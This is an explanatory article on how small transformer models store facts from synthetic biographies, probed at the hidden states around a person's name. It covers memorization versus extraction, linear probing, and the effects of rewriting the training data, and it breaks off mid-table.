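# Where Language Models Store Biographical Facts: Probing Hidden States Around a Person's Name

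## Synthetic biographies, memorization and extraction

A language model can memorize a text word for word and still fail to answer a simple question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this gap in *Physics of Language Models* by training small models on the biographies of 100,000 fictional people. Given the opening of one biography, that of Anya Briar Forger, a model from these experiments completes the rest correctly, including her employer and the city where she worked. When asked which company she worked for, the same model usually gets it wrong, even after further training on thousands of questions of the same form about other people.

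The network must store the employer somewhere, because the model can complete the biography. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, of Meta, and Yuanzhi Li, of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, proposed that the failure depends on whether the fact becomes available as soon as the model has processed the person's name or only after it has also processed other parts of the biography. They tested this idea with probes, small classifiers that try to predict a fact from the network's internal activity. They released the paper in September 2023 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024.

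### What a language model computes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text. The main model here has 124 million parameters. To generate text, the model picks a likely token, appends it to the input, and repeats.

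The models in this research are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by looking it up in a table called the embedding layer. Further layers then update these vectors in sequence. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. The main model has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers. A biography of 73 tokens yields 73 hidden states per layer. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the current position.

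Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. In a left-to-right model, a position can't receive information from later ones, so the hidden state at "Forger" can draw on "Anya" and "Briar" but not on anything later in the biography. If someone can read Anya's employer from the hidden state at the end of her name, and the earlier text didn't mention it, it must have come from the model's parameters.

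*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarizes how earlier interpretability work describes successful recall. The first attention layer combines the tokens of a name into one representation at the name's last token. Feed-forward networks, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, then act roughly like a lookup table with that representation as the key. A late attention layer selects the attribute needed to continue the text. This describes models that recall facts well, and training on biographies is not guaranteed to produce such a mechanism.

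### Two tests for one fact

Memorization here means correctly predicting the attribute tokens given the biography text that preceded them in training. An attribute is one of six facts about a person: birth date, birth city, university, major, company and company city. Extraction means giving an attribute in answer to a question that identifies the person only by name. In Allen-Zhu and Li's example, a model might complete a sentence about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace with "Hodgenville" because it fits the training text, yet fail when asked where he was born.

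The two tests give the model different inputs. When it completes the employer in Anya's biography, the preceding text includes her name, birth date, birth city, university and major, all in the exact wording of the training text. The prediction could rely on any of this. The question includes little besides her name.

Other researchers make a similar distinction in different terms. Zucchet and colleagues reserve "knowledge" for information that a model has stored independently of the form in which it appeared in training. By this definition, the fact that Paris is the capital of France is knowledge, while the exact sentence stating it is memorized. To separate the two, they test models on biographies worded in ways that the training data never used for that person. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verbatim memorization from factual memorization,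 and tests the latter with questions about facts that appeared in the model's training data only in documents.

"Extraction" has a different meaning in research on training-data leakage, which *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reviews. There it means getting a model to reproduce the rest of a training passage when given its beginning, commonly 50 tokens of output from a 50-token prompt. By that definition, getting a model to recite Anya's biography is a successful extraction. Here the recital counts as memorization, and extraction requires the model to answer the question.

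### Why the people are invented

A commercial chatbot that correctly gives Lincoln's birthplace may have derived the answer from a biography, or its training data may have included the same question with its answer. If the model was trained on internet text, nobody can rule out the second explanation. Deleting the question and retraining would not settle the matter because, as Allen-Zhu and Li point out, the data could still contain a close paraphrase, a French version or an ungrammatical one.

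A second problem, noted by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, is that it is hard to establish how often a fact occurs in a real training corpus. Without that number, researchers can't easily tell whether a model failed to learn a fact or barely encountered it. Training a model from scratch on invented people solves both problems, because the researchers wrote and counted every sentence about a person such as Anya Briar Forger.

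Random facts have another advantage, which Zucchet and colleagues stress. No fact follows from another, so a correct answer reflects recall and not reasoning. The company city is an exception in Allen-Zhu and Li's data. But synthetic biographies are less realistic. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider them rather formulaic, and built their own dataset from fictional events, described in the style of news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and similar texts. Because details of plausible fiction can be guessed, they had to put each question to a strong model without the supporting document and flag the ones it could still answer. When attributes are drawn at random, the chance of a correct guess is known in advance.

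Two later papers in the same series reuse the biographies. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) uses them to measure how much knowledge a model of a given size can hold, and *Physics of Language Models* (2025) uses them to compare network architectures. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) builds short biographies around the same six kinds of attribute, then gives half of its 2,000 people contradictory biographies to study how a model handles the conflict.

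### The bioS and bioR datasets

The main dataset, bioS, starts from a table of profiles. Allen-Zhu and Li drew each person's first, middle and last name from pools of 400, 400 and 1,000 English names, and redrew duplicate full names. They then drew five of the six attributes independently, with every value equally likely.

| Attribute | Possible values | Sentence templates |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 200 years × 12 months × 28 days = 67,200 | 46 |
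| Birth city | 200 US cities | 49 |
| University | 300 US institutions | 49 |
| Major | 100 | 52 |
| Company | 263 | 47 |
| Company city | follows from the company | 48 |

The company city is the location of the company's headquarters, so everyone who works for Meta Platforms works in Menlo Park. A model that always answered "New York, NY" would get the company city right 13.7% of the time, because that share of the companies have their headquarters there. Blind guessing is right much less often for the other attributes, such as about one time in 263 for the company.

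Nobody checked the profiles for plausibility. Birth years run from 1900 to 2099, so some people have a degree and a job but a birth year decades in the future, and others may have been born long before their employer existed. This doesn't matter here because the models have no other information about the world for the profiles to contradict.

A program turns each profile into six sentences, one per attribute, by choosing a template for each sentence at random. An entry reads roughly like this:

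> Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. She comes from Princeton, NJ. She graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She studied Communications. She had a job at Meta Platforms. She worked in Menlo Park, CA.

The full name appears once, at the start, and a randomly assigned pronoun (he, she or they) replaces it afterwards. The templates allow about 13 billion wordings of a single profile, even with the sentence order fixed. The basic version of the data, bioS single, has one wording per person and always gives the attributes in the order of the table. Other versions add wordings, shuffle sentences or repeat the full name.

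For the second dataset, bioR, Allen-Zhu and Li prompted a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama language model to write a 50-word biography from each of the same profiles. They repeated each request until the text contained all six attributes. These biographies read more like ordinary web prose, with attributes in varying order and added details such as promotions, spouses and children.

### Pretraining on the biographies

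The main model follows the design of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li made one change, replacing GPT-2's encoding of word order with rotary position embeddings, which let attention depend on the distance between two tokens instead of their absolute positions. For bioR they used a wider model with 302 million parameters.

The models started from random parameters and trained only on biographies. The training program picked entries at random, joined them into sequences of 512 tokens with a special marker between entries, and fed the model 96 sequences at a time for 80,000 steps. That comes to about 3.9 billion tokens. Since bioS single has only about 7.3 million, the model trained on each biography about 540 times. The bioR model trained for 150,000 steps, or around 1,000 passes.

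By the end of training, the models predicted the attribute tokens with well over 99% accuracy. Memorization in the sense defined above is therefore nearly complete, so a failure to learn the biographies doesn't explain later errors.

Limited capacity is also an unlikely explanation. The five independent attributes allow about 10^14 combinations, so specifying one person's profile takes roughly 47 bits, and the main model has 1,240 parameters per person.

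### Asking about the other half of the people

At this point the model has been trained only on biographies, which contain no questions. Jurafsky and Martin explain that ordinary language models answer questions because their training data contain many questions followed by answers, which makes an answer the likely continuation. This model has not learned that pattern, so asking it questions directly would test very little.

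Allen-Zhu and Li therefore added fine-tuning, a second stage of training in which a pretrained model continues to learn on a smaller, more specific dataset. They wrote six fixed-form questions per person, one for each attribute. They fine-tuned the model on the questions and answers for half of the people and tested it on the questions about the other half. QA accuracy is the share of answers about this second half that match the correct attribute word for word.

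The pretraining data include the biographies of all 100,000 people. Fine-tuning uses questions and answers about only the first half, which teach the model what a question looks like and what kind of answer it calls for. The model is not trained on the questions or answers about the second half, so it can answer those questions correctly only by drawing on the biographies or by a lucky guess. Correct answers about the first half would prove little, because the model could have memorized them during fine-tuning.

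One might still worry that fine-tuning damages what pretraining stored. In full fine-tuning every parameter can move, and a model that trains heavily on new material can lose old material. To guard against this, Allen-Zhu and Li also used low-rank updates, a method known as LoRA. It freezes the original parameters and adds a small correction to selected weight matrices. If W is a frozen matrix of 768 × 768 numbers, the adapted model uses

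W + BA

where B has 768 rows and r columns, A has r rows and 768 columns, and only B and A change during training. With r = 8 that is 12,288 trainable numbers beside 589,824 frozen ones, about 2%. For most of their question-answering experiments they set r to 8 or 16 in the matrices that steer attention. They allowed a larger correction, of rank 128, in the embedding layer, because questions look so unlike biographies.

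### Linear probes

QA accuracy registers whether the right answer comes out, and a wrong answer says little about what went wrong inside. For that, Allen-Zhu and Li turned to the hidden states themselves. A linear probe is a classifier that takes one hidden state from a frozen model and predicts some property from it. In the notation of Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on interpretability methods, it computes

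ŷ = W·h + b

where h is the hidden state and training sets only the weights W and the offsets b. A probe for the company would have 263 rows in W, one for each possible employer. Each row gives its employer a score, a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in h plus an offset, and the employer with the highest score is the prediction.

A classifier this simple can do little computation. If it reliably predicts Anya's employer from a single vector, the vector must contain the employer in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Allen-Zhu and Li call their probes "nearly linear" because they also train a small low-rank update to the embedding layer, which helps adapt the frozen model to the change of task.

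## Two ways to store a memorized biography

A model that has memorized Anya Briar Forger's biography predicts her university correctly when it reaches that point in the text. In bioS single, where each person has one entry in a fixed order, it has by then read her name, birth date, birth city and the opening of the university sentence. Her name alone might have been enough, or the model might have needed the rest. Two conditional probabilities separate these possibilities:

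p(university | name)

p(university | name, earlier biography text)

Memorization makes p(university | name, earlier biography text) high for the correct university, but p(university | name) can still be low. Both are predictions from the model's hidden state just after it reads the text to the right of the bar, before it writes anything further.

Storage is *name-linked* when one can recover the attribute after the model has read only the person's name. It is *chained* when one can recover the attribute only after the model has also read earlier biography text, such as other attributes. If a model can recall MIT from Anya's name alone, its storage counts as name-linked, even if it can also recall MIT from her birth date and birth city.

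In both cases, the facts are stored in the weights, whereas a hidden state exists only while the model processes an input. When Allen-Zhu and Li write that an attribute is stored on a person's name, they mean that the model can compute the attribute once it has read the name. A chained model also has Anya's university in its weights, but to retrieve it, the model needs some combination of name, date, place and phrasing that is complete only partway through the biography.

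A biography also contains words that indicate which attribute comes next, such as "She graduated from". In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) call these words the relation, and they measured its contribution separately. They fine-tuned three models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters on fixed-order biographies of 10,000 invented people. They froze the models and trained linear classifiers to predict an attribute after four kinds of input: the name alone, the name and the relation, all the earlier text without the relation, and all the earlier text with it. Accuracy was much higher for the two inputs that included the relation. The wording of a question also supplies a relation, so a model might answer correctly even when a classifier predicts the attribute poorly from the name alone.

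### Why next-token training permits chaining

For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, pretraining minimizes the loss

−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Each term in the loss scores a prediction made from all the preceding text. In bioS single, the text before Anya's university always includes her birth date and birth city, so no term scores a prediction of the university from her name alone. The loss by itself doesn't favor name-linked storage, because a chained model and a name-linked model would both have a loss close to zero at that point if they both gave MIT a probability close to 1.

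*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte et al., 2024) makes a more general version of this argument. The probability of a text is a product of conditional probabilities, one for each token, and the tokens can be taken in any order. Left-to-right training fits one order, and a model can be optimal on that order but perform poorly on another. With two tokens, a model can give a high value for p(x₂ | x₁)·p(x₁) and a low value for p(x₁ | x₂)·p(x₂), although the two products would be equal in any consistent distribution.

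In their test on bioS biographies of 10,000 people, a left-to-right model gave the birth date for a full name with 100% accuracy and the full name for a birth date with 0%. Shared birth dates can't explain the 0%, because about 86% of those people had a unique date if the dates came from the same 67,200 possibilities. Predicting a university from a name skips over text instead of reversing it, but pretraining on bioS single never scored that prediction either.

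Chaining also requires the earlier text to contain enough information to identify the person. The count below follows from the pool sizes in Allen-Zhu and Li's paper, though the paper doesn't report it. If N people (here 100,000) are spread at random over K equally likely combinations, each person shares a combination with about N/K others, and a fraction of about e^(−N/K) share theirs with nobody.

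| What the model has read, leaving out the name | Combinations | Other people who match, on average | People with no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 1.5 | 23% |
| Birth date and birth city | 13.44 million | 0.007 | 99.3% |
| Birth date, birth city and university | 4.03 billion | 0.00002 | over 99.99% |
| Only the wording, up to the university | 110,446 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Only the wording, up to the major | 5.74 million | 0.02 | 98% |

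On average, about 1.5 other people share a person's birth date. Birth date and birth city together identify about 99% of people without their names. A model could therefore ignore the name, associate each pair of date and city with a university, and predict the university correctly for about 99.6% of people. This is higher than 99% because the model can still be right about one of two people who share a pair. Accuracy well above 99% on the training biographies is therefore not evidence that the model uses the name to predict the university.

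The last two rows leave out the attributes as well. Because bioS single has one entry per person, Anya's birth date always appears in the same one of 46 templates, her birth city in the same one of 49, and so on. By the time the text reaches the major, these templates are enough to identify almost anyone. The calculation assumes that each template is recognizable before its attribute appears, which isn't always true. In "She calls Palmdale, CA her birthplace", for example, the template's last words come after the city. Even so, a model could learn to predict a major largely from the wording of the preceding sentences.

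### Shortcuts in other tasks

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) found a related shortcut in a path-finding task. Several paths lead outward from a central node, and the model must write out the one that ends at a given goal. During training, the model receives the correct earlier steps as input, a practice called teacher forcing. Once it has the first step, it can find most of the later ones by looking up the only edge that leads onward, without determining which path reaches the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

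In the graph task, the shortcut leaves too little training signal for the difficult first step, and models fail even on new graphs of the same kind. Chaining is less harmful. Earlier attributes serve as similar cues, but the model still recites the biographies correctly and has difficulty only when the cues are missing.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the argument to strings that list two siblings and then their parent. It argues that a next-token learner learns to predict the second sibling from the first, although the parent determines both. Anya's attributes are a bit like siblings, with her name as the parent. The comparison is imperfect because the parent comes last in those strings, while a biography opens with the name. A model trained on biographies has the name available for every prediction, so it could learn to predict an attribute either from the name or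 from the attributes before it.

Which one the model learns may depend on how training proceeds. According to Zucchet and colleagues, once attention links an attribute to the name tokens, errors in predicting the attribute directly change what the model computes at the name. Before that, the corrections spread over irrelevant tokens. Their training texts repeat the full name in every sentence, shuffle the sentences and vary the templates, so the name is the only identifying cue that always precedes an attribute. They found that attention to the name tokens increased before the models learned facts about individuals. In bioS single, the date, city and phrasing before a university are as constant as the name, so the data don't favor the name over these other cues.

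Allen-Zhu and Li call chaining "flawed logic". They describe a model that infers Anya's employer from her birthday and university. Their probes suggest that the bioS single model does something like this, since the probes can barely predict the company until just before it appears. The inference is bad reasoning about the world, because being born on a particular day and attending MIT doesn't make anyone an employee of Meta. But it solves the training task, because a birthday and university together almost always identify one person in the data, and that person's employer never changes. The flaw matters only when the model has to name the employer without first reading the birthday and university.

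### Cases that strain the definitions

The birth date comes first in bioS single, so the model can't predict it from an earlier attribute. The phrasing isn't enough either, since each of the 46 birth-date templates introduces around 2,200 people. A model that predicts the date correctly must be using the name. This makes the birth date the best candidate for name-linked storage, but the prediction might also depend on the exact phrase that follows the name. Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that a probe's accuracy for the birth date could rise after phrases such as "was born on". After fine-tuning, their model answered 33% of birth-date questions correctly, far more than for the other attributes but well below what we would expect if the name were always enough.

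Chained storage doesn't imply that the model ignores the name, because the birth city could depend on the name and the date jointly. A model that used only the date would get at most about 52% of birth cities right. But it would need to add very little of the name, since date and first name together are unique for about 99.6% of people. The storage is chained if the model can recover the city from this combination but not from the full name alone.

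The same thing can happen within a single attribute. In their companion paper on knowledge manipulation, also titled *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li report that a model may correctly give someone's full birth date but fail when asked only for the year. In the training text, the year always follows the month and day. About 300 people share each month and day, so the model must also use the name to get the year. But the name alone may not be enough, in which case the model can produce the year only after generating the month and day from the name.

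The company city is different because the company determines it completely. A model can cover all 100,000 people by learning where 263 companies have their headquarters, and it sees each of those facts in about 380 biographies. Chaining is sound reasoning here and would give the right city even for a person the model had never encountered. The storage is chained if the model can produce "Menlo Park" only after "Meta Platforms" has appeared in the text. It is name-linked if the model can produce the city from Anya's name before the text mentions the company or the city. This holds even if the model internally recalls the company first, because the definition depends on which input is enough, not on how many steps the computation takes.

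Some attributes are only partly recoverable from the name. Suppose a probe that reads only names predicts the university correctly 30% of the time, and guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time. Storage could be name-linked for 30% of the people and chained for the rest, or the name could narrow the choice to about three universities for everyone. The overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities. It makes more sense to treat name-linked and chained storage as the ends of a scale, and to compare the accuracy after the name both with guessing and with the accuracy after the full preceding text.

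Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for occupation, the fourth attribute in their biographies, using the name plus the relation as the shorter input. In a Llama model trained first on biographies and then on questions, accuracy with the shorter input was 47.8% of the accuracy with the full text. In one trained on both together, it was 81.6%, so both models fall between the two ends of the scale.

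### What a question leaves out

A question about Anya's university contains her name but not the birth date, birth city or phrases that preceded the university in her biography. Their absence makes little difference with name-linked storage, because the name is the key. In chained storage, that missing text is part of the key, and fine-tuning on questions about other people doesn't supply it.

The model's left-to-right predictions do still determine a university for her, if one combines them by the rules of probability. Leaving the wording aside,

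p(university | name) = Σ p(date | name) · p(city | name, date) · p(university | name, date, city)

where the sum runs over all possible dates and cities. For a model that has memorized Anya's biography, nearly all of this sum comes from the correct date and city, and it points to MIT. But the model doesn't automatically calculate the sum when it answers directly, and its direct prediction need not agree with it. If the model first wrote out her date and city in the familiar form, it could continue to the university as it does when reciting.

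To answer immediately, the model would have to perform the same lookups one after another within its 12 layers. Pretraining on bioS single gives it no practice at this, because the date and city are always already in the text. Allen-Zhu and Li reach a similar conclusion from the questions about birth years in the companion paper, where the model has to state the month and day before it can give the year.

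## Query-based probing: what can be read from the name alone

A language model reading a biography of Anya Briar Forger can identify her from other details as well as her name. To test whether the name alone is enough, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the pretrained model only her full name and trained a classifier to predict her attributes from the resulting hidden state. They call this query-based probing, or Q-probing.

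They also used a second method, position-based probing or P-probing, which runs a whole biography through the model. It takes the hidden state at the token just before each of the six attributes and tries to predict all six attributes from each state. This shows how early in the text an attribute becomes readable. But even the earliest position comes after some biography text, which Q-probing removes. If Anya's entry begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on", the first P-probe reads the hidden state at "on", after three words that always follow her name in bioS single.

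### From a name to a prediction

The input is a starting token, the full name and an ending token. It passes through the model's 12 layers, and the probe takes the last layer's hidden state at the ending token. This vector has 768 numbers in the main model and 1,280 in the larger model used for bioR.

Next comes batch normalization, which puts the numbers in the vector on a common scale. During training, it takes each number h_j, subtracts the average μ_j of that number over the current batch of 200 names, and divides by its standard deviation σ_j. It then applies a trained factor γ_j and a trained offset β_j:

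z_j = γ_j · (h_j − μ_j) / σ_j + β_j

A linear classifier then turns z into one score per possible answer. Every input ends with the same token, so the hidden states probably have a lot in common, and subtracting the average brings out the differences between people. After training, batch normalization ordinarily uses fixed values of μ and σ, so each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, plus an offset. P-probing instead uses layer normalization, which is not strictly linear because it computes the average and standard deviation within each vector.

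There are 11 prediction tasks, each with its own trainable parameters. For five attributes, one probe predicts the first token and another predicts the whole attribute. Their accuracies can differ because a model that recites from left to right initially needs only the first token of a university's name, and can work out the rest after writing it. In P-probing, Allen-Zhu and Li found that accuracy for whole university names was below 100% even where other results were nearly perfect. For the birth date, they predicted only the first token, the month. There are 67,200 possible dates and only 50,000 people in the probe's training set, so nearly half of the dates would have no training example.

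Those 50,000 people are half of the total, and the other half is for testing. A probe with adjustable parameters could memorize some of the people it trains on, especially since each appears about 120 times in 30,000 training steps, but it can't memorize people in the test half. Suppose Anya is in the test half. About 125 people in the training half share her first name, but their employers are random, so the probe can't learn from them that she works at Meta. If a probe reliably predicts employers for people in the test half, the information must come from what the model learned in pretraining.

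The transformer layers stay frozen throughout. Dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero, stays on while the probe trains and makes overfitting harder.

### A larger change to the embeddings

The bare name is an unusual input for this model because, in pretraining, a name always leads into a sentence, and the marker that separates entries comes only after a complete biography. The entry after the marker is about a randomly chosen person, so if the probe's ending token is that same marker, nothing in pretraining would have trained the model to encode Anya's employer at that position.

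To adapt the frozen model to the new format, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a low-rank update to the embedding layer. The update has the same form as the LoRA correction BA, but is added to a frozen table with 50,256 rows, one per token. Each token's vector can shift only along r directions that all tokens share.

| Probe | Main rank r | Trainable numbers in the update | Higher rank tested |
|---|---|---|---|
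| P-probing, bioS | 2 | 102,048 | 4 |
| Q-probing, bioS | 16 | 816,384 | 64 |
| Q-probing, bioR | 32 | 1,649,152 | 128 |

r = 2 is enough for P-probing because its input is a biography like those the model trained on. Q-probing has to compensate for a change of format, as does fine-tuning on questions, where a large embedding update also helped.

The update may do more than make the format familiar. Each task has its own update, so training could turn the ending token into a cue for one attribute, similar in effect to "She had a job at". Such a cue could matter a good deal, since Zhang and colleagues got much higher accuracy when their input included the relation. It wouldn't undermine the test, however, because the ending token is the same for everyone and so can't identify Anya.

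A low Q-probing score could still mean that the update was too small for the model to handle the unusual input. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore repeated the experiments with four times the rank, 64 for bioS and 128 for bioR, and concluded that the smaller updates were sufficient. The input format is therefore unlikely to explain low accuracy. Changing the attention or feed-forward layers might still make more facts readable, but no version of Q-probing altered those layers.

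### Just after the name

The Q-probe in *Physics of Language Models* reads the hidden state at the ending token, one position after the name, so it leaves open where the model retrieves the fact. The paper's abstract describes a person's attributes as linearly encoded in the hidden embeddings of names in well-trained models, which taken literally suggests a reading at "Anya", "Briar" or "Forger".

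The layers at "Forger" might retrieve Anya's employer, Meta, and attention might then copy it to the ending token. Or the layers at "Forger" might only combine the three names into a representation that identifies Anya, and the layers at the ending token might then look up her employer. The Q-probe would succeed in both cases. Distinguishing them would require probing the hidden states at "Forger" at several layers.

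Reading only the last layer at "Forger" could miss an employer that the model retrieved in a middle layer. In pretraining, the last layer's vector is trained to predict the next token, typically the start of a phrase such as "was born on", so the employer might no longer be readable from it.

A fact "on the name" belongs to the whole name, not to any one part of it. In bioS, about 250 people are called Anya and about 100 are called Forger. Only the combination can point to Meta, so the model has to combine information from all the name's tokens. Q-probing therefore fits the definition of name-linked storage, which doesn't assign the attribute to a particular token or layer.

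### One person under both probes

Suppose we want to predict that Anya works for Meta. Every probe in the table below can use her name, but the other available cues vary by probe.

| Where the probe reads | Biography wording already read | Attributes already read |
|---|---|---|
| P-probing, before the birth date | "was born on" | none |
| P-probing, before the birth city | the above and "She comes from" | birth date |
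| P-probing, before the company | the above, "She graduated from", "She studied" and "She had a job at" | birth date, birth city, university, major |
| Q-probing, after the name | none | none |

If P-probing succeeds only immediately before the company name, the model may depend on any of the earlier cues. If it succeeds at the first position, the only possible cues are the person's name and one phrase. If Q-probing then fails for the same model, either the phrase mattered or the model couldn't process the person's name on its own. The comparison of ranks makes the second explanation less likely.

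The phrase "was born on" can help to predict a person's employer, even though it is unrelated to jobs, because it can help to identify the person, as can the rest of the wording in bioS single. If a model ignored middle names, first and last name together would be unique for about 78% of people, and adding the phrase, which is one of 46, would raise this to about 99.5%. These figures follow from the sizes of the name pools and assume that the phrases are equally common.

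A model like that would lose some accuracy without the phrase, but it wouldn't fail completely. Near-total failure would suggest that it can retrieve the attribute only from the name and phrase together. By the definitions used here, such storage is chained because it depends on the wording, even though no other attribute is involved.

"Was born on" also signals that a date comes next, and the model might look up the birth date only when a date is needed. Q-probing would then fail even if the name were enough to identify Anya, unless the trained ending token prompted the lookup. Running P-probing on Anya's entry with a birth-date phrase that never appeared in it could test whether "was born on" helps to identify her or only signals a date. The unfamiliar wording should lower the accuracy if the original phrase helps to identify her, but not if it only signals a date.

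The birth date also shows that successful probing at the first position doesn't guarantee correct answers. For the bioS single model, P-probing at that position predicted the birth month with 100% accuracy, but the fine-tuned model answered only a third of the birth-date questions correctly. The gap may arise partly because the month is easier to predict than the full date, and partly because the question lacks the familiar phrase.

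The probes can also disagree in the other direction, with first-position P-probing underestimating name-linked storage even though its input contains the full name and more. At "was born on", the last layer has to predict "October", and pretraining doesn't require it to hold Anya's employer too. A model might be able to recall the employer from her name and still have nothing about it in that vector. In Q-probing, the ending token has no birth date to predict, and its embedding can adapt to the task.

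Removing the biography matters even more for bioR, where a Llama model wrote the text freely. One bioR entry describes Johnathan Charles Wade as "a successful insurance agent who works for Allstate". A P-probe applied just before "Allstate" can use the hint "insurance agent", because the model trained on many biographies of people at insurance companies and could have learned to associate the job with those employers. The probe might then predict an insurer even if the model recalls nothing about Wade. A Q-probe's input contains only his name, so it lacks this hint.

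### Results with and without rewriting

Q-probing accuracy is low for models pretrained on one biography per person and much higher when pretraining includes rewritten versions. Allen-Zhu and Li found very similar results on bioS and bioR, so the effect doesn't depend on the template sentences in bioS. They probed only GPT-2 models, though they also tested question answering with a Llama architecture.

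Whether a probe's accuracy is low depends on how often guessing would be right, which can be often for first tokens. Many university names begin with the same word, so a probe that always chose the most common first token would be right 37% of the time. The same strategy would be right 14.8% of the time for the company city, 8.3% for the birth month and 1.5% for the company. A probe that always named the same university in full would be right only about 0.3% of the time, so whole-attribute accuracy is the better guide for universities.

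The low result on bioS single agrees with P-probing. At the first position, where the P-probe had the person's name and the opening phrase, it predicted the first token correctly for 5.9% of birth cities, 38.0% of universities and 15.4% of company cities, compared with 2.5%, 37.0% and 14.8% for always guessing the most common token. If the name and a familiar phrase together reveal so little, the name alone is unlikely to reveal much more. The same model predicts these attributes almost perfectly during recitation, so its storage of them is largely chained.

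Q-probing's high accuracy on the bare name shows that models trained on heavily rewritten biographies can recover a person's attributes without an opening phrase. P-probing can't show this. Its first-position accuracy was close to 100% for all six attributes when each person had five differently worded entries with shuffled sentences, but the opening phrase may have contributed, since each person had only five of them.

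Q-probing also resembles a question more closely than P-probing does, because Q-probing and questions both identify a person only by name. Its accuracy broadly tracks QA accuracy across the training conditions. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same relationship in a bidirectional model, which can use text on both sides of a word.

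## How rewriting the training text moves attributes onto the name

The models that could recover Anya Briar Forger's employer from her name differed from the models that couldn't only in the text that presented the facts. Both groups had the same design and trained for the same number of steps on the same facts. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the text in three ways, alone and in combination, producing 15 rewritten versions of bioS to compare with bioS single.

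*Multiplicity* means writing several entries per person, with the same facts in different words. *Permutation* means shuffling the order of the sentences. *Full-name repetition* means using the person's full name wherever the basic version has a pronoun. Here is how each one changes a biography of Anya cut down to two sentences:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Basic | Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. She had a job at Meta Platforms. |
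| Reworded | Anya Briar Forger came into this world on October 2, 1996. She developed her career at Meta Platforms. |
| Shuffled | Anya Briar Forger had a job at Meta Platforms. She was born on October 2, 1996. |
| Full name repeated | Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. Anya Briar Forger had a job at Meta Platforms. |

For bioR, Allen-Zhu and Li asked Llama for five separate biographies of each person. They didn't shuffle these, because Llama already varies the order of the facts. Full-name repetition in bioR also replaces partial names such as "Anya".

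The models trained for 80,000 steps with or without rewriting. With five entries per person, those steps cover each entry about 108 times instead of 540, so the model still trains on roughly 540 biographies of Anya. Entries that repeat the full name are longer, so the model trains on somewhat fewer of those.

### What each kind of rewriting adds

The first-position P-probe, which uses only the name and an opening phrase, shows the differences most clearly. The table gives its accuracy in predicting the first token of two attributes.

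| Training text | Company | Birth city |
|---|---|---|
| No model: always guess the most common token | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| One entry, fixed order (bioS single) | about 2% | 5.9% |
| Five reworded entries, fixed order | 5.5% | 44.6% |
| Five reworded entries, fixed order, full name in every sentence | 98.1% | 100% |
| Two reworded entries, each shuffled | over 90% | over 90% |
| Five reworded entries, each shuffled | at least 99.8% | at least 99.8% |

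All the rewritten versions here include rewording, so the table shows what repetition and shuffling add to it, and not what either does alone.

Rewording alone barely helped with the employer, although it does make phrasing a worse cue. With 500,000 entries instead of 100,000, the share that can be matched to a single person by their templates up to the university sentence falls from 40% to about 1%. A model that identified Anya by her phrasing would also have to learn five phrasings instead of one. But her birth date, birth city, university and major are the same in all five entries and always come before her employer, so the model can still predict the employer from them without using her name.

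The birth city gained much more, probably because fewer cues come before it. The only earlier attribute is the birth date, which most people share with someone else. But in bioS single, the birth date and the template of its sentence together uniquely identify about 97% of people. When the wording varies, the name becomes a more reliable way to distinguish people with the same birth date.

Adding the full name to every sentence raised the probe's accuracy on the company from 5.5% to 98.1%. The training loss alone doesn't explain this, because the earlier attributes are still there in the same order, and a chained model could predict the text as well as before. But the model can now learn to use the name more easily. In bioS single, the employer comes roughly 50 tokens after the only mention of the name, whereas here the name opens the employer's own sentence. If the layers learn to retrieve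 Meta after the name in the fifth sentence, they'll probably do much the same after the name in the first sentence, where the probe reads, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position and this model doesn't encode absolute positions.

Shuffling changes which predictions the model is trained to make. When Anya's company sentence comes first, only her name and one phrase come before "Meta Platforms", so the model has to predict her employer without any earlier attribute, which bioS single never required. Shuffling also makes the other cues less consistent, since her university comes before her employer in some entries and after it in others.

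With five reworded and shuffled entries, the probe predicted all six attributes at the name with at least 99.8% accuracy, although the next sentence uses only one of them. Any of the six could have followed the name, so a model that has retrieved them all by then can continue with whichever comes next.

On bioR, P-probing gave very similar results, with attributes becoming readable earlier as the pretraining data included more rewriting.

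### Why a single shuffle doesn't help

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested a version in which each person has one entry and a program shuffles its sentences once. The order differs from person to person, but Anya's never changes. The text before her employer is therefore as constant as it was in bioS single, and chaining still works for her.

Suppose that a model trained on this version can recall only the next attribute at the first position. Each attribute comes first for one person in six. For those people, the probe should always be right, and for everyone else it can only guess. If g is the accuracy of always guessing the most common token, the probe's expected accuracy is

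1/6 + 5/6 × g

Allen-Zhu and Li don't report this calculation, but it comes close to their measurements:

| Attribute | Guessing (g) | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
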